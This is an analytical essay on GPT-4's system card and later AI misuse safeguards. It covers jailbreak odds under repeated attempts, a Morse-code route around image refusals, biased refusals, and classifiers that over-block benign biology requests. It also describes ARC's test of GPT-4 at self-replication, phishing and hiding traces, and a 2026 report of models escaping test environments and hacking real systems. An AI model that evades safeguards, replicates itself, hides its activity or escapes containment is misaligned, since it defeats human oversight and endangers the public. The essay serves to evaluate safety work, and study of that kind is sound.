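OpenAI accepted that capabilities learned in pre-training "remain latent" after fine-tuning, so the harm a jailbreak can do depends on what those capabilities are. OpenAI's outside experts compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about unconventional weapons and found that it shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But its answers were often too vague to use, its longer answers contained more mistakes, and a weapon requires more than information. A jailbreak of GPT-4 was therefore a limited danger in 2023. The same weakness would be more dangerous in a more capable model, and OpenAI wrote that safeguards would eventually need "extremely high degrees of reliability". Later research confirmed that people could bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and similar models or remove them through further training.

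### Average refusals and determined attackers

The 82% figure is an average over a fixed list of prompts, whereas a determined attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

The table compares a hypothetical model that fails 1% of the time with another that fails 82% less often, or 0.18% of the time.

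| Attempts | Chance of success at 1% | Chance of success at 0.18% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 59.4% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 83.5% |

The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success against the first model and 385 against the second. An 82% improvement therefore means the attack takes about five and a half times as many attempts. This is worth having because many people would give up first, but a program that sends prompts automatically could make 385 attempts quickly.

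Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose two models each answer 1% of the requests in a test. The first fails at random, so any prompt works about once in a hundred tries. The second always refuses 99% of the prompts and always answers the other 1%. Repeating a refused prompt to the second model is useless, so the formula overstates the danger of doing that. But it greatly understates the danger once someone learns of a prompt that works, because that prompt works on the first try and can be shared with thousands of people. Both models would have the same average score, and OpenAI's published results don't distinguish between them.

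Attackers also learn from refusals and change their approach, which a test with a fixed list of prompts doesn't capture. The time skilled people take to break the safeguards is a better measure of resistance to attack, but OpenAI gave no such figure for GPT-4.

### Other languages

According to a footnote in the system card, OpenAI had designed, built and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from a US-centered point of view. Most of the pre-training and alignment data was in English. OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards carried over to other languages, but had not tested this robustly. Most of the outside experts it recruited had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that this probably influenced which risks they looked for.

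OpenAI had tested GPT-4's knowledge much more widely than its refusals. It reported that on versions of MMLU in 26 languages, GPT-4 beat the best English-language score of earlier models in 24. People who wrote to GPT-4 in Latvian or Swahili were therefore using a very capable model whose refusals had been tested much less in their language.

An average can hide a problem like this. If 95% of the prompts in a test are in English, and the model fails on 2% of those and 30% of the rest, its overall failure rate is only 3.4%. OpenAI did not break down the 82% figure by language, so it is safest to read it as describing GPT-4's behavior in English. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to make the opposite error, mistaking some harmless text for hate speech in unfamiliar languages and cultures.

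The system card also reports that, in some circumstances, GPT-4 accepted image requests written in Morse code that it refused in plain English. OpenAI must have added this passage after the launch, because it mentions DALL·E 3, a later image generator. OpenAI credited the discovery to Shane Jones, a software engineer outside the company.

### Bias and unequal refusals

OpenAI reported that both GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch continued to reinforce social biases. This limits what one can conclude from the low rate of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, because a text can rely on a stereotype without being toxic.

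In one example, a user asked who was getting married. GPT-4-early wrote sample sentences in several styles about a couple called Lisa and Mark, assuming a marriage between a woman and a man. GPT-4-launch replied that it couldn't provide information about individuals' personal lives. This refusal avoids the biased answer but doesn't show whether the model still makes the same assumption. Asking for a short story about a wedding would be a better test.

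Refusals can help when a prompt plainly invites a stereotype, but OpenAI warned that they can also make bias worse. A model might refuse to write demeaning jokes about one group but agree to write them about another. Suppose a test has 100 requests for such jokes, 50 about each of two groups. A model that refuses 45 requests about each group has the same 90% refusal rate as a model that refuses all 50 about one group and 40 about the other, but the second model treats the groups unequally. Detecting this requires separate refusal rates for each group, which OpenAI did not publish.

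Some versions of GPT-4 hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote, as though the question were open. Such hedging can itself be offensive, but a grader checking only for disallowed content would not flag it.

The automated classifiers that help enforce the rules can themselves be biased. OpenAI's example is a harmless love story that a classifier accepts when the couple is heterosexual but may label unsafe when it includes queer characters. OpenAI had used classifiers to sort GPT-4's training prompts, so a mistake like this could have taught the model to refuse harmless love stories with queer characters. OpenAI wrote that more testing was needed to make sure its classifiers didn't worsen such inequalities.

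### The Alignment Research Center's test

The exchange with the TaskRabbit worker was part of a test in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a rented cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, copy itself and become harder to shut down. Other tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity.

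Because GPT-4 had done poorly, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. The word "probably" was appropriate, because ARC had tested earlier versions and couldn't fine-tune them. The released model could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas were among the factors that had limited the earlier versions.

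Modest improvements at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a long task. A model that succeeds at each of five steps 60% of the time finishes the task about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it finishes 59% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar tasks could produce a gain of this kind, so a failure without it is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge these risks in GPT-4-launch, but it released the model without waiting for either.

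The result also became outdated quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 leading systems. The self-replication tasks were simplified, and the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective.

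Outside testers have since gained better access at some companies. Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company, and CyberScoop says they have "employee-like access" to its models. METR grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4.

### Images and custom fine-tuning

OpenAI also excluded GPT-4's image abilities and custom fine-tuning from the scope of the 2023 card. The exam results in the technical report include scores for the version that could process images, so OpenAI's claims about ability covered more of the product than its claims about safety did. OpenAI addressed images later in 2023 in a separate document, the *GPTV System Card*. It describes how early users tried the feature, beginning in March with Be My Eyes, an organization that makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision.

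Custom fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data, could weaken the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model or make it better at a dangerous task. The reported fall in responses to disallowed requests applies only to the model as OpenAI trained it. OpenAI recommended that developers allow for "capability jumps" from fine-tuning in their safety tests.

### Several layers of protection

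Since training had not closed these gaps, OpenAI recommended several layers of protection. Its usage policies prohibited certain activities, including high-risk government decisions in areas such as policing and asylum. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for violations, and users who repeatedly sent prompts that broke the rules could be warned, temporarily suspended or, in severe cases, banned. Companies that built products on GPT-4 could filter text with OpenAI's Moderation API, and OpenAI asked them to tell their users about the model's limitations, partly to reduce overreliance.

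Monitoring is particularly useful against repeated attempts. Suppose again that each attempt to get a harmful answer works 1% of the time, and that OpenAI detects and bans the user after 5% of the failed ones. The chance of success before a ban is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.05}\approx 17\%$$

Without monitoring, a patient enough attacker would almost certainly succeed. Monitoring leaves the attacker far fewer attempts in this example, although the model is no better at refusing. With ten accounts, the attacker's probability of success goes back up to about 84%, so the company also has to make new accounts hard to get.

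Safety layers add less protection when they share the same weaknesses. OpenAI used GPT-4 to help write its content rules and to label data for training its classifiers. If GPT-4 misclassified a certain kind of request, a classifier trained on its labels might misclassify it too.

Some safeguards are also outside an AI company's control. One of OpenAI's experts connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and, starting from a harmless leukemia drug, used it to find related compounds for sale. When the expert tried to buy one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address. The package still arrived at the expert's home, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether this was a mistake or the supplier knew that the buyer worked at a university.

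### Misuse safeguards in 2025 and 2026

Safeguards on the best-protected models are now much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart, and its experts took 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of harmful request, had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

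GPT-4's system card has no measurement of this kind. The fortyfold increase is real progress, but it started from only ten minutes, so the new figure is still less than seven hours. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The increase applies to one pair of models and one kind of request, and protection varied considerably between models.

Anthropic relied heavily on safeguards outside the model when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Separate AI classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. Both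 products therefore have the dangerous abilities, much as OpenAI had described for GPT-4, and the classifiers control who can use them.

The tests before the launch were more demanding than anything OpenAI reported in 2023. Outside participants spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the classifiers for rewards and found no universal jailbreak. Another tester sent harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely is "likely impossible", and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. For the same reason, it began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, which helps it find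 attacks spread over many requests.

These classifiers also block legitimate requests. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic had set them to catch most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a biologist would trigger them constantly. Most interventions probably affect people with no bad intentions. If 50 of 1,000 users trigger a classifier and only one of the 1,000 is malicious, at least 49 of the 50 are harmless. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to block some benign requests at first and was working to block fewer. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US export control directive, so the public had only three days to try the new safeguards before the interruption.

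In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, he wrote that Anthropic had by November paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He added that it had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. OpenAI had released GPT-4 with jailbreaks it knew about, but a successful jailbreak then gave access to a much less capable model.
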